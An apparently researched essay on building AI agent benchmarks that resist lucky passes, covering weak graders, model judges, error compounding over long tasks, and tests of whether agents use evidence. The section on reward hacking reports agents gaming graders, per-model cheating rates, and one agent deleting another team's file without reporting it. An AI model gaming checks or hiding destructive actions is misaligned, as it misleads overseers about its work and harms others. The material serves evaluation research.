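In SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source software, one agent passed a task with an incorrect fix because the test was too weak to catch the error. The task involved a charting library that failed to draw a trend line when some of the data were missing. The correct fix is to drop every data point that lacks either its x value or its y value. The agent's program instead dropped the missing x values and the missing y values separately, and stopped with an error if the two lists then had different lengths. The test had removed both values from the same five points, so the lists matched and the program passed. If one point lacked only its x value and another lacked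 only its y value, the lists would still have equal lengths, but the program would pair some x values with the wrong y values.

According to earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite, wrong programs could pass about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks people had checked by hand. Better tests changed about 24% of its leaderboard positions because many agents had nearly the same score.

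Random inputs don't solve the problem if they are too similar. KernelBench tests the ability to write fast programs for graphics chips, and it compares each program's output with that of a correct program on random numbers. The size and layout of the data stayed the same, so programs that would break on other sizes still passed. For some tasks, even changing the numbers made no difference to the correct output. One task turns a list of n numbers into fractions that add up to 1, then takes their average. That average is always 1/n, so a program could give the right answer while ignoring its input.

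To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues asked the model o3-mini to look for flaws in a sample of programs and write tests that would expose them. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on a much larger collection of programs that an earlier project had generated. The original grader had overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

Several weak checks together can be hard to satisfy by accident. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, describes a task in which the agent must install Windows XP on a simulated computer. The grader looks for 12 specific Windows files on the disk, but the files alone wouldn't show that Windows runs, so it also compares the screen with pictures of the login page. A matching screen wouldn't show that the agent had created the right user account, so the grader also searches for an image that is present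 only if the setup created it. The first official release of Terminal-Bench omitted the task because it took too long to run.

Bercovich also warns against tests that check how an agent solved a task when only the result matters. Such tests usually err by failing good work, but they can also pass bad work, for example if they confirm that a program uses a certain library without checking its output.

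### Models as judges

A language model can grade answers that no simple program could, such as an explanation or a plan, but it can also accept answers that are obviously wrong. In one WebArena task, an agent had to find how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. The agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the model grading it accepted the answer.

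Some WebArena questions have no answer, and the agent is supposed to say so, but the grader also accepted an empty reply. An agent that does nothing can therefore pass 4.4% of the tasks, far fewer than in τ-bench but enough to change the ranking of two agents with similar scores. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's grading flaws inflate scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

A judge can have high average accuracy and still mishandle a blank reply, a list of ten possible answers or a text written to persuade it. Designers won't find these failures if they test the judge only on sincere attempts. Under the checklist, they should provide evidence that the judge is accurate, gives the same verdict each time and agrees with people, and separate evidence that it can resist manipulation.

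The rules for the third version of Terminal-Bench allow a model judge only in rare cases, and only if the designer can show that it essentially never makes a mistake. Bercovich suggests, for example, showing that several different models always reach the same verdict. That would reveal an inconsistent judge, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a comparison with careful human graders.

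### Repairing CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. An agent passes if it succeeds at one of several kinds of attack, and the grader has to detect whether the attack worked. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to find two faults in this grader while the benchmark was still in development.

For one kind of attack, the grader searched the database's log for a certain command. The command could appear in the log even if the database never ran it, so agents got credit for failed attacks. Correcting this check removed an overestimate of 32.5 percentage points.

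For another kind of attack, the application had to contact a forbidden server, but the grader didn't check whether the contact came from the application. Zhu and colleagues noticed the fault because agents passed this check in every trial run, which was suspicious for a difficult attack. Fixing the check lowered the agents' success rates by another 10%.

Both checks looked for a sign that normally accompanies a successful attack, but an agent could produce that sign without carrying out the attack. Similarly, in the refund task, a grader that looks for the words "refund issued" in the shop's log will pass an agent that writes those words there without issuing a refund.

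### Agents that look for the weakness

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent satisfies the check without doing the intended task. Some agents do this systematically, and perhaps deliberately. An audit of eight agent benchmarks, published in April 2026 by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported flaws that let agents score highly without doing the work. Another audit, which Bercovich helped carry out, found that an agent could game over 15% of the tasks in five command-line benchmarks.

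An agent that searches for a way around the grader doesn't rely on luck, so designers can't estimate the risk from the success rate of random actions. Bercovich recommends that designers tell an agent to cheat on the benchmark before they release it, then read the trajectories to see where it succeeded. Even if that agent finds no way to cheat, a stronger one might.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat without being told to. The tracker gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which each model cheated across the scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon's was 8.0%. At the high end were Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

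Small differences between these rates mean little. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1%, which has a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to come from a single scenario or the margin of error.

The rates also count behavior other than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. A rate of 62.8% therefore doesn't mean that 62.8% of a model's passes on other benchmarks are undeserved, because that share depends on how many of the tasks can be gamed and how often the model could have done them honestly.

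Counting how often agents cheat also requires grading, because a person or a model has to recognize the cheating in a long trajectory. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This reliably counts uses of the planted shortcuts, but an agent may also find others.

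## When does blocking guesses make a test unfair?

Methods that stop guessing can also fail an agent that has the ability the test is meant to measure. In the refund task, an agent might find the password in the log, open the database and pick the right order, but enter "$49.99" in a field that accepts only "49.99". It would then fail with the same score as an agent that never opened the log.

### Small mistakes in long chains

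An agent that gets 99% of steps right and can't repair its mistakes completes a chain of 100 steps only 37% of the time. Stopping blind guesses takes far fewer steps. With ten options per step and no feedback, four steps cut the chance of a lucky pass to 1 in 10,000, and the same agent completes them 96% of the time. The other 96 steps may mostly measure how rarely the agent makes mistakes.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied such slips by giving models a task that required no planning. Each model received a list of common five-letter words paired with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, went from there to having the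 correct total in fewer than half of its runs within 15 turns.

Earlier mistakes also made later ones more likely. The more of a model's earlier answers the researchers replaced with wrong ones, the lower its accuracy was on turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories full of errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

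Small differences in accuracy become very large over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it has a 50% chance of completing

H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. When Sinha and colleagues gave reasoning models many words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If slips are independent, GPT-5 made one in about 9,750 steps and Gemini one in about 540. On a task with 2,000 such steps, GPT-5 would succeed about 81% of the time and Gemini 2%, although both get more than 99.8% of single steps right.

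However, slips aren't fully independent. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave models repetitive tasks, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell faster with length than it would if slips were independent.

Making a task longer may also make its early steps harder. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, had Qwen3-8B work through chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. Most of the difference seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave the model the second half as a new task, with the correct starting value, it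 made about as few errors as on any short task.

### Slips or bad plans?

Agents usually have to make their own plans, so their failures on long tasks can have other causes. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected over 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on web, command-line, database and robot tasks. As tasks got longer, planning errors and forgotten instructions became the main problems. For example, one agent filtered a shop's products to show only new ones but later put a refurbished one in the basket. A language model classified most of these failures, after agreeing well with a person on a trial set of 40.

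One way to check whether a task's length causes agents to fail is to shorten it. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), agents run a simulated company for 500 days and try to finish with as much cash as possible. Even when the researchers cut the period to 50 days, no model finished with more cash than it started with. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the failures, although 50 days may be too short for some investments to pay off.

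Final scores can't show whether blocking guesses makes a test unfair. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that results on a set of research and programming tasks roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person. At a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. Ord later concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. But Zhao shows that a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same results, because the long tasks that agents complete are mostly the easy ones.

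Zhao recommends recording at fixed checkpoints whether an agent is still on track. Giving partial credit for early steps would make them guessable again, but checkpoints avoid this problem if they don't count towards the score.

Current models still do worse on longer tasks. In one part of *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for 3D scenes in which one event causes the next, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short tasks. Its score fell less when it used OpenAI's own coding harness.

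### Letting agents repair mistakes

A long chain is much less of a problem for an agent that can notice and correct its errors. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number the records in a ledger, then secretly raised its count by ten. The model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each new message included the correct count, it recovered within two steps in all 20 runs.

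Hiding all feedback to prevent step-by-step guessing also removes the information an agent needs to recover from mistakes. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raised success rates on long tasks by letting agents return to an earlier state with information from their previous attempts. However, saved positions also make trial and error easier, as they do in *TextQuests*.

With enough error correction, an agent can complete an extremely long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs that takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs. For each move, the system asked a model repeatedly until one answer was a set number of votes ahead. If each vote is right 99% of the time and all the wrong votes agree, a lead of four votes picks the wrong move about once in 96 million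 moves, which gives the system a 99% chance of completing the whole puzzle.

Relatively small models without special training in reasoning were good enough for the million-step puzzle, because each move was simple and the researchers had already divided the puzzle into moves. A task that long can therefore require less reasoning than a short one in which the agent has to work out the steps itself.

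### Clerical and conceptual difficulty

Bercovich came to a similar view while reviewing submissions to Terminal-Bench, arguing that adding more images to process or more of the same work doesn't make a task better. A half-hour task is more interesting if the agent spends that time struggling with the problem than if it spends it waiting for code to compile. Adding volume may not even make a task harder for a model, which can compare a million lines of logs in seconds.

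Bercovich thinks difficulty should be *conceptual*, meaning that it should come from finding an approach, reasoning about the problem and working out what went wrong. *Clerical* difficulty comes from things like a complicated output format. Bercovich's example of a clerical failure is the dollar sign in the refund task. Getting formats right matters in real work, but Terminal-Bench isn't mainly meant to test it.

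A conceptually harder version of the refund task might put three passwords in the log, so that the agent has to work out from later entries which one is still valid. A clerically harder version might require the agent to report the refund in a form with 20 formatting rules. An agent that follows each rule 98% of the time would get the whole form right only 67% of the time, even if it always refunded the right order.

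### Details that nobody can work out

A task can also be hard to guess because its instructions leave out something essential. Suppose they leave three choices open, each with four equally reasonable options, and the grader accepts only one combination. An expert who does everything else perfectly still has to guess these choices, and will pass once in 64 attempts on average. The low pass rate makes the task look resistant to guessing, even though it comes from forcing the expert to guess.

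Wu's *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks* describes a scientific benchmark task in which the agent had to build a model of photosynthesis in leaves, but the instructions didn't give the constants. Wu's coding assistant tested the grader by changing the reference solution to use other constants and equations that a plant scientist could defend. Some of these versions failed badly.

Wu didn't want to supply the constants, because agents would then only have to turn them into code. The solution was to name the family of models the agent should reconstruct and clarify which measure of light the data used. The agent still had to find the equations and constants in the scientific literature, but the task now made clear which ones it needed. Wu distinguishes hiding the answer, which exams do all the time, from hiding the question.

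### Telling a hard task from a broken one

If every agent fails, the score alone doesn't show whether the task is hard or broken. To find out, a designer can first check the *reference solution*, a script that completes the task. Bercovich wants this script to find each fact before using it. In the refund task, the script should read the log and extract the password. If its author has typed the password into the script, it will still work when the log contains no password.

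Automatic checks can miss impossible tasks. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* examined computer-generated websites for training agents.

The 2026 paper reports that before repairs, 12.4% of the tasks passed an automatic feasibility check but were impossible according to both a separate program and the researchers. Repairs reduced this share to 2.3%.

People who didn't write the task can test it using only the information an agent would get. If several experts reach different answers and can all defend them, the instructions are probably incomplete. One person's success is weaker evidence that the task is fair, because that person may have happened to make the same assumptions as the author.

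Failed trajectories often show what went wrong. Bercovich suggests running an agent five times and looking for what the failures have in common. In one case, GPT-5 got stuck because it kept opening files in nano, an interactive text editor it couldn't operate. That was a real weakness, though perhaps not the one the task's author wanted to measure. Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking into unexpected results, such as agents that consistently fail an easy task.

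### Correct answers marked wrong

Even when a task is fair, the grader may reject a correct solution. Some of OSWorld's checks depend on particular elements of a web page. After the benchmark came out, several websites changed their layout, addresses or functions, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the section score of the best open-source agent at the time by 28 percentage points. Since 13 out of 46 is also 28%, the estimate implies that the agent would otherwise have passed nearly all the broken tasks. The effect on the whole benchmark was smaller because the other sections didn't have this fault.

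Saved copies of the websites would prevent this problem. For written answers, the grader can accept equivalent forms, such as "$49.99" and "49.99", and the instructions can state any required format. But long formatting instructions add clerical difficulty again, so a simple format is usually better.

A wrong reference solution is harder to notice. In CyberGym, a security benchmark, agents write an input that triggers a known flaw in a program. The input passes if it crashes the original program but not the repaired one. This check works only if the repair is complete. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) found inconsistent materials in 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4%), and in 217 tasks the repair was incomplete.

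In one of these tasks, an input from the model GLM-5.3 crashed the original program in the right place. The grader rejected it because it also crashed the repaired version, apparently through a part of the code that the repair had missed. In another task, GLM-5.3's input crashed only the original, but the auditors built a similar one that crashed both. Luck can therefore affect whether an agent passes such a task, because the result can depend on which valid input it chooses, even though a random input would almost never work.

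### Scores too low to rank agents

When nearly every attempt fails, a benchmark can't reliably show which agent is better. Suppose one agent's true completion rate is 2% and another's is 1%. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, the better agent will score higher only about 60% of the time. With rates of 40% and 20%, it would almost always score higher.

Long chains can give agents of very different ability the same low score. An agent that gets 90% of steps right completes 59% of five-step tasks, while one that gets 80% right completes 33%, but both will almost certainly score zero on a hundred 100-step tasks. Wang, Bai and colleagues saw the gaps between models shrink on web, command-line and database tasks once the tasks became long enough for most attempts to fail.

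Including shorter versions of the same tasks would let a benchmark distinguish between weaker agents. A benchmark on which every model scores near zero can still become useful later, as FrontierMath did.

### Choosing between lucky passes and unjust failures

The table compares five designs. The capable agent gets each step right 99% of the time. A retry means the environment reports a wrong choice and allows one more try at that step.

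| Design | Chance that a blind guesser passes | Chance that the capable agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| One step, a million options | 1 in a million | 1% |
| Six steps, ten options each | 1 in a million | 6% |
| Six steps, ten options each, one retry per step | 1 in 15,625 | 0.06% |
| 100 steps, ten options each | 1 in 10^100 | 63% |
| 100 steps, ten options each, one retry per step | About 1 in 10^70 | 1% |

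When guesses are blind, a designer can keep both lucky passes and unfair failures rare by using a short chain with many options per step, or by allowing a retry in a longer chain.

Informed guesses are harder to block without also failing capable agents. If habit leads an agent to the right option 70% of the time, the chain needs 26 steps to bring that agent's chance of passing below 1 in 10,000. The capable agent fails a chain of that length 23% of the time. The designer can avoid many of these failures by making each step harder to predict instead of adding more steps, for example by requiring an arbitrary code that the agent has to read from a file.

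Which error matters more depends on what the score is for. A shop that wants an agent to handle refunds loses money if the agent passed the test by luck. But if a test checks whether an agent can break into computer systems, failing a capable agent is more dangerous, because people may then release it without the safeguards it needs.

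## Does a pass show that the agent reasoned systematically?

Designers who make a benchmark hard to guess usually hope a pass will show that the agent worked the answer out. The argument goes like this:

1. A blind guess almost never passes.
2. The agent didn't recall the answer, find a leaked copy or get past a weak grader.
3. The only other way to pass is to gather evidence and reason from it.
4. So an agent that passes has reasoned.

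A long action chain or a huge answer space supports only the claim that blind guessing is unlikely to succeed, which designers can test by running a random player. It is harder to confirm that the agent had no access to the answer. Even if both claims are true, the agent could have passed by making an informed guess, searching by trial and error, or finding a fix that works for reasons it doesn't know, instead of reasoning from evidence.

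Suppose an agent passes 400 of 1,000 attempts at the refund task. In 300 of those passes, it reads the password in the log. In the other 100, it tries the shop's name followed by the year before looking anywhere, and gets in. A quarter of its passes then involve no evidence about the password, whether a blind guess would succeed once in a million tries or once in a trillion.

### What "systematic" can mean

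Suppose the agent has opened the shop's database and has to find the customer's order among 5,000. It could do this in at least three ways:

- **Exhaustive search.** The agent tries to refund each order in turn until the tool accepts one. This is systematic in the everyday sense, because the agent never repeats itself and is sure to finish. It takes about 2,500 tries on average and no understanding of the shop.
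- **Elimination guided by evidence.** The customer wrote that she bought headphones last week. The agent lists the 200 orders for headphones, keeps the eight from last week and finds her name on one of them.
- **Planning with a model of the environment.** Before acting, the agent works out that the refund tool needs an order number, that the number is in the database and that the database needs a password. It predicts what each action will do and chooses a sequence that should end in a refund.

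People disagree about whether it matters how an agent solves a task. On one view, the ability that counts is solving the task, by whatever method. A customer seeking a refund gets her money back either way, and few people would discount a chess program's win because it searched through millions of positions.

Chollet has argued since 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and has practised. On that view, an agent that needs 2,500 tries is less intelligent than one that only has to try a shortlist of eight, even if both find the order. ARC-AGI-3's scoring follows the same idea.

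Whether a benchmark should accept exhaustive search depends on what its score should predict. Exhaustive search is a good method if attempts use few resources and do no harm, but not if every wrong refund costs the shop money. Using few actions doesn't prove that an agent reasoned either, because an agent that remembers the solution needs the fewest. GPT-6 Astra's low action counts on ARC-AGI-3 therefore couldn't show on their own whether it had reasoned systematically.

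### Repairs without a diagnosis

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) scored separately whether an agent could fix a system and whether it knew what was wrong. Each simulated organism has 20 genes with invented names, three outside signals and three measurable traits. The researchers introduce one fault by fixing a gene's activity at high or low, or by leaving a signal permanently on. The agent experiments on the organism, names the fault, and then proposes a treatment to return the traits to normal. There are 20 × 2 + 3 = 43 possible faults, so a random guess at the fault is right about 2% of the time.

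Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each restored all 20 organisms in a medium-difficulty set, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 11 and Sonnet only seven. A treatment can work despite a wrong diagnosis because changing a different gene, further along the chain of effects, can cancel out the fault. A benchmark that scored only whether the organisms were restored would have given both models 100%.

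The agents usually had the evidence they needed. For 53 of the 60 organisms in the full study, the available experiments could single out the true fault. When an experiment could rule out a rival explanation, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions. They named the right fault in only 30% of the sessions where they did so. About 24% of the experiments they chose could separate the true fault from a rival, little better than the 19% for random choices.

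To find out where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues gave seven models the records of real investigations and two possible faults. When the records also stated what result to expect from every experiment under each fault, the models picked the right fault 88% to 100% of the time. When the models had to work out the expected results themselves, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

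Elimination depends on this step. A Mastermind player can cross out a code only after working out what reply that code would have produced. These agents gathered evidence and often passed, but many of them didn't use the evidence to eliminate anything. (The Claude models in the study are several releases old, so current ones may do better.)

### Grading the evidence as well as the answer

A benchmark can withhold credit for a correct answer unless the agent looked at the evidence for it. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) does this for agents that trace faults in a company's data. In one example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because an earlier step used the previous day's exchange rates. Two agents both blame the exchange-rate table. One has opened the table and followed its effect through the payments, but the other has read only the dashboard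 figure and a log, so it gets no credit.

In the benchmark, a correct answer counts as supported if the agent inspected at least half of the items on a path linking the fault to the symptom. Seven models found the cause in 48% of runs on average. Seventy-five of their 431 correct answers (17%) were unsupported.

All 75 unsupported correct answers came from cases with an explicit error message or a failing test. When a figure was wrong but nothing raised an error, all 105 correct answers were supported. The error messages probably revealed some causes, for example by naming a renamed column. In a separate test with GPT-5 mini, the researchers withheld the logs and described the symptom only vaguely. Unsupported correct answers fell from 15% of runs to none, and overall accuracy fell from 35% to 10%. The vaguer symptom prevented informed guesses, but it may also have removed information that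 an honest investigator would use.

In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with 500 faults in online services made up of many connected programs. They introduced the faults themselves so they could trace how each one spread. Across 11 models, agents named at least one correct source of the problem in 76.0% of cases, but linked it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. In about a fifth of the cases where agents named a correct source, they didn't show how it caused the problem. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) reports the same kind of gap using paths that people marked by hand.

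For actions such as refunds, the order of events matters too. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for a refund only if the agent has already confirmed the facts that justify it for the right charge. Reading "$49.99" on one charge doesn't count as checking another charge of the same amount. Claude Opus 5 was right in 97.7% of cases when it only had to judge whether a proposed action was justified, but it met the full standard in 60.3% when it had to investigate and then take a single action itself. Some of those failures were wrong or missing actions, so the gap doesn't measure how often the agent made a correct refund without first confirming the facts.

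### When a different route is also a good one

An agent can lose credit for a sound investigation if the grader expects a different one. Kwok and colleagues found that in seven of their 64 tasks, an agent could follow a shortest route from symptom to cause and still inspect less than half of the expected evidence.

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, tried to allow for alternative solutions by comparing each successful coding run with several other successful runs at the same task. They classed 122 of 1,136 passes (10.7%) as lucky. In 42 of these, the agent kept making similar attempts until one worked, and in 41 it made a partial fix that still passed the tests. But 15 of the 122 were valid solutions that differed from the other successful runs.

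This kind of comparison can also miss shortcuts. If most successful agents took the same shortcut, it would become part of the standard for a good run.

Graders face the same problem with written solutions. In MMReason, the benchmark of questions about pictures, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each step of a model's solution with a reference solution. A step that GPT-4o couldn't verify got half a mark, because a problem can have several valid solutions.

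| Model | Correct final answers | Score for steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 42.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.1% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24.9% | 33.3% |

These models are old, but the table shows how step scores can separate models that do equally well on final answers. The scores are hard to interpret, though, because a solution made up entirely of unverifiable steps would get 50%, more than any model in the table. GPT-4o, which came first, was also grading its own work.

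### Why the written reasoning isn't enough

A model's written steps don't always match its answer. Yao and colleagues show a case in which a model calculates a wrong number and then picks the correct option. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examined 132 failures on simple text procedures, most of them by small models. In 42 of these, the model worked out the right result step by step but then wrote down a different answer.

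A reader can spot the mismatch in these cases. When the explanation is sound and leads to the right answer, it's much harder to tell that the model would have given the same answer without it. Checking a record of the agent's actions avoids relying on its explanation, but the record shows only which files the agent opened, not whether their contents affected the answer.

### Quizzing the agent

Another approach is to ask the agent what it has learned. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called Task2Quiz. Agents complete tasks in small text-adventure worlds, then answer questions about those worlds, such as where an object is, how two rooms connect or which key fits a lock. The benchmark has 30 worlds, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions.

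GPT-5.1 completed 68.8% of the tasks and answered 50.2% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B completed 34.4% of the tasks but answered 58.6% of the questions correctly. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor indicator of how well an agent understands its environment.

How the quiz is scored may explain part of this reversal. If an agent never entered the kitchen, the benchmark labels questions about the kitchen as unanswerable, and the correct response is to recognize that. An agent that fails many tasks may see less of the world and so get more of these questions. Other questions ask for a yes or no, which an agent can guess correctly half the time.

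An efficient agent can also get a low quiz score. GPT-5.1 scored 62.5% on the location of objects but 35.9% on hidden properties, such as whether a box was locked. An agent usually has to try opening a box to learn whether it's locked, and it has no reason to do that if the task doesn't involve the box. To test whether an agent understood its solution, a designer could limit the quiz to facts the solution depends on.

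### Taking the evidence away

The earlier test for dependent chains, deliberately breaking a link, can also show whether a particular agent needs the evidence. *Recall or Recheck?* (2026), a benchmark for agents in mobile environments, checks each task with all of its evidence, with none of it, and with selected pieces missing.

The designer has to hide the fact everywhere without hiding anything else the agent needs. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) lists every tool response that would reveal a fact and hides the fact in all of them for the whole run, so the agent can't recover it by reading the same record again. The rest of each response stays visible, because if the designer hid a whole payment record, for example, the agent might fail only because it no longer knew the amount.

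In controlled tests, Lin and colleagues found that agents may retrieve relevant information and still act without the decisive support for that action. An agent that relied on that support should have kept looking or stopped.

Kwok and colleagues ran a small version of this test with DeepSeek V4 Flash. When the agent opened an item on the expected path, it saw only a message that access was restricted. Across 17 tasks where the agent had previously given a correct, supported answer, its answer changed in only two. The other 15 answers weren't necessarily guesses, because the agent may have found the same information elsewhere. The researchers also didn't repeat the ordinary runs to see how often answers change when nothing is hidden. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent used a file just because it opened the file.

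An agent that passes without the evidence may have ignored it all along, or may use the evidence when available and guess only when it is missing.

### Changing a fact

Changing a fact instead of removing it can separate these two explanations. If the designer changes the order number, an agent that reads the database will refund the new order, while an agent that relies on memory will try the old one.

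Changing a fact is a much more informative test when the answer space is large. If the designer picks the new number at random from 5,000, an agent that ignores the evidence has a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching it. If there were only two possible orders, it would match half the time. However, a large answer space alone doesn't show how an agent reached the correct answer.

Changing a fact midway through a run tests whether the agent updates its plan. The ledger experiment in the previous section was a simple test of this kind. Qwen3-8B continued from the altered count every time, so it based its next number on the last one in the conversation instead of recounting the records.

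An agent may also react to any change in a task, important or not. *HERA* (2026), which tests whether agents decline tasks when they should, uses two controls for its altered tasks: undoing the change must make the task solvable again, and irrelevant changes must leave it solvable. A designer can run an agent on the same controls to see whether it responds to the fact itself or just to an unfamiliar detail.

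### Asking for the same success again

*Humanity's First Exam* tests whether models can repeat a success when the question changes slightly. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four closely related versions. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. On average, they answered all four versions correctly four times each, 16 answers in all, in 85.8% of the groups. The models answered in one turn without tools, so the test doesn't cover planning or exploration.

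GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on whole groups, where all 16 answers had to be right. If its mistakes had been spread at random, it would have passed only about 70% of the groups (0.978^16). Its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong, so most of its correct answers weren't luck.

An agent that passes consistently may still be using a shortcut. In τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed the same tasks every time. Variants of a task expose a shortcut only if it gives the wrong answer to some of them. Kelly and colleagues found that in about 8% of wrong answers, the model had accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle whose details had changed.

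An inconsistent agent isn't necessarily a poor reasoner, either. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, such as miscounting objects. People also make careless mistakes. Individual testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, and a person with that accuracy would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time if their mistakes were independent.

### Testing the refund task

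A designer could apply these checks to the refund task by making several versions of it:

| Change | What an agent that uses the evidence should do | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the password from every file the agent can read | Report that it can't open the database | A refund means it guessed or remembered the password, or found another way in |
| Set a new random password and put it in the log | Use the new password | Trying the old one first suggests memory |
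| Give the customer's order a new random number | Refund the new number | Trying the old number suggests memory |
| Change the password after the agent has read the log, and have the login page say that the log has been updated | Read the log again and continue | Repeating the old password suggests that it isn't updating its plan |
| Change the engineer's name in the log | Pass as before | A failure suggests that any change can throw it off |

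The message on the login page makes the midway change fair, because without it the agent would have no particular reason to read the log again.

Suppose the agent passes 18 of 20 ordinary runs, none of 20 without the password, and 17 of 20 with a new password and order number. By the rule of thumb from the section on ARC-AGI-3, the true success rate without the password could still be as high as 15% after 20 failures in a row. The runs with new values are stronger evidence, because the agent could hardly have produced a new random password 17 times without reading it.

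These results would show that the agent relies on the log, but not that it reasons much. A program that searches every file for the word "password" and copies whatever follows could get into the database in every version where the password is available.

To test reasoning by elimination, the designer could put three passwords in the log, have later entries cancel two of them, and lock the account after one wrong try. An agent that picks a password at random gets in a third of the time. If the designer makes nine versions and varies which password is valid, that agent has a 1 in 19,683 chance of passing them all.

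An agent could still pass all nine by looking for the word "cancelled" and avoiding the passwords next to it. The designer can check for this by having the engineer write "use the one from Tuesday" in some versions instead.
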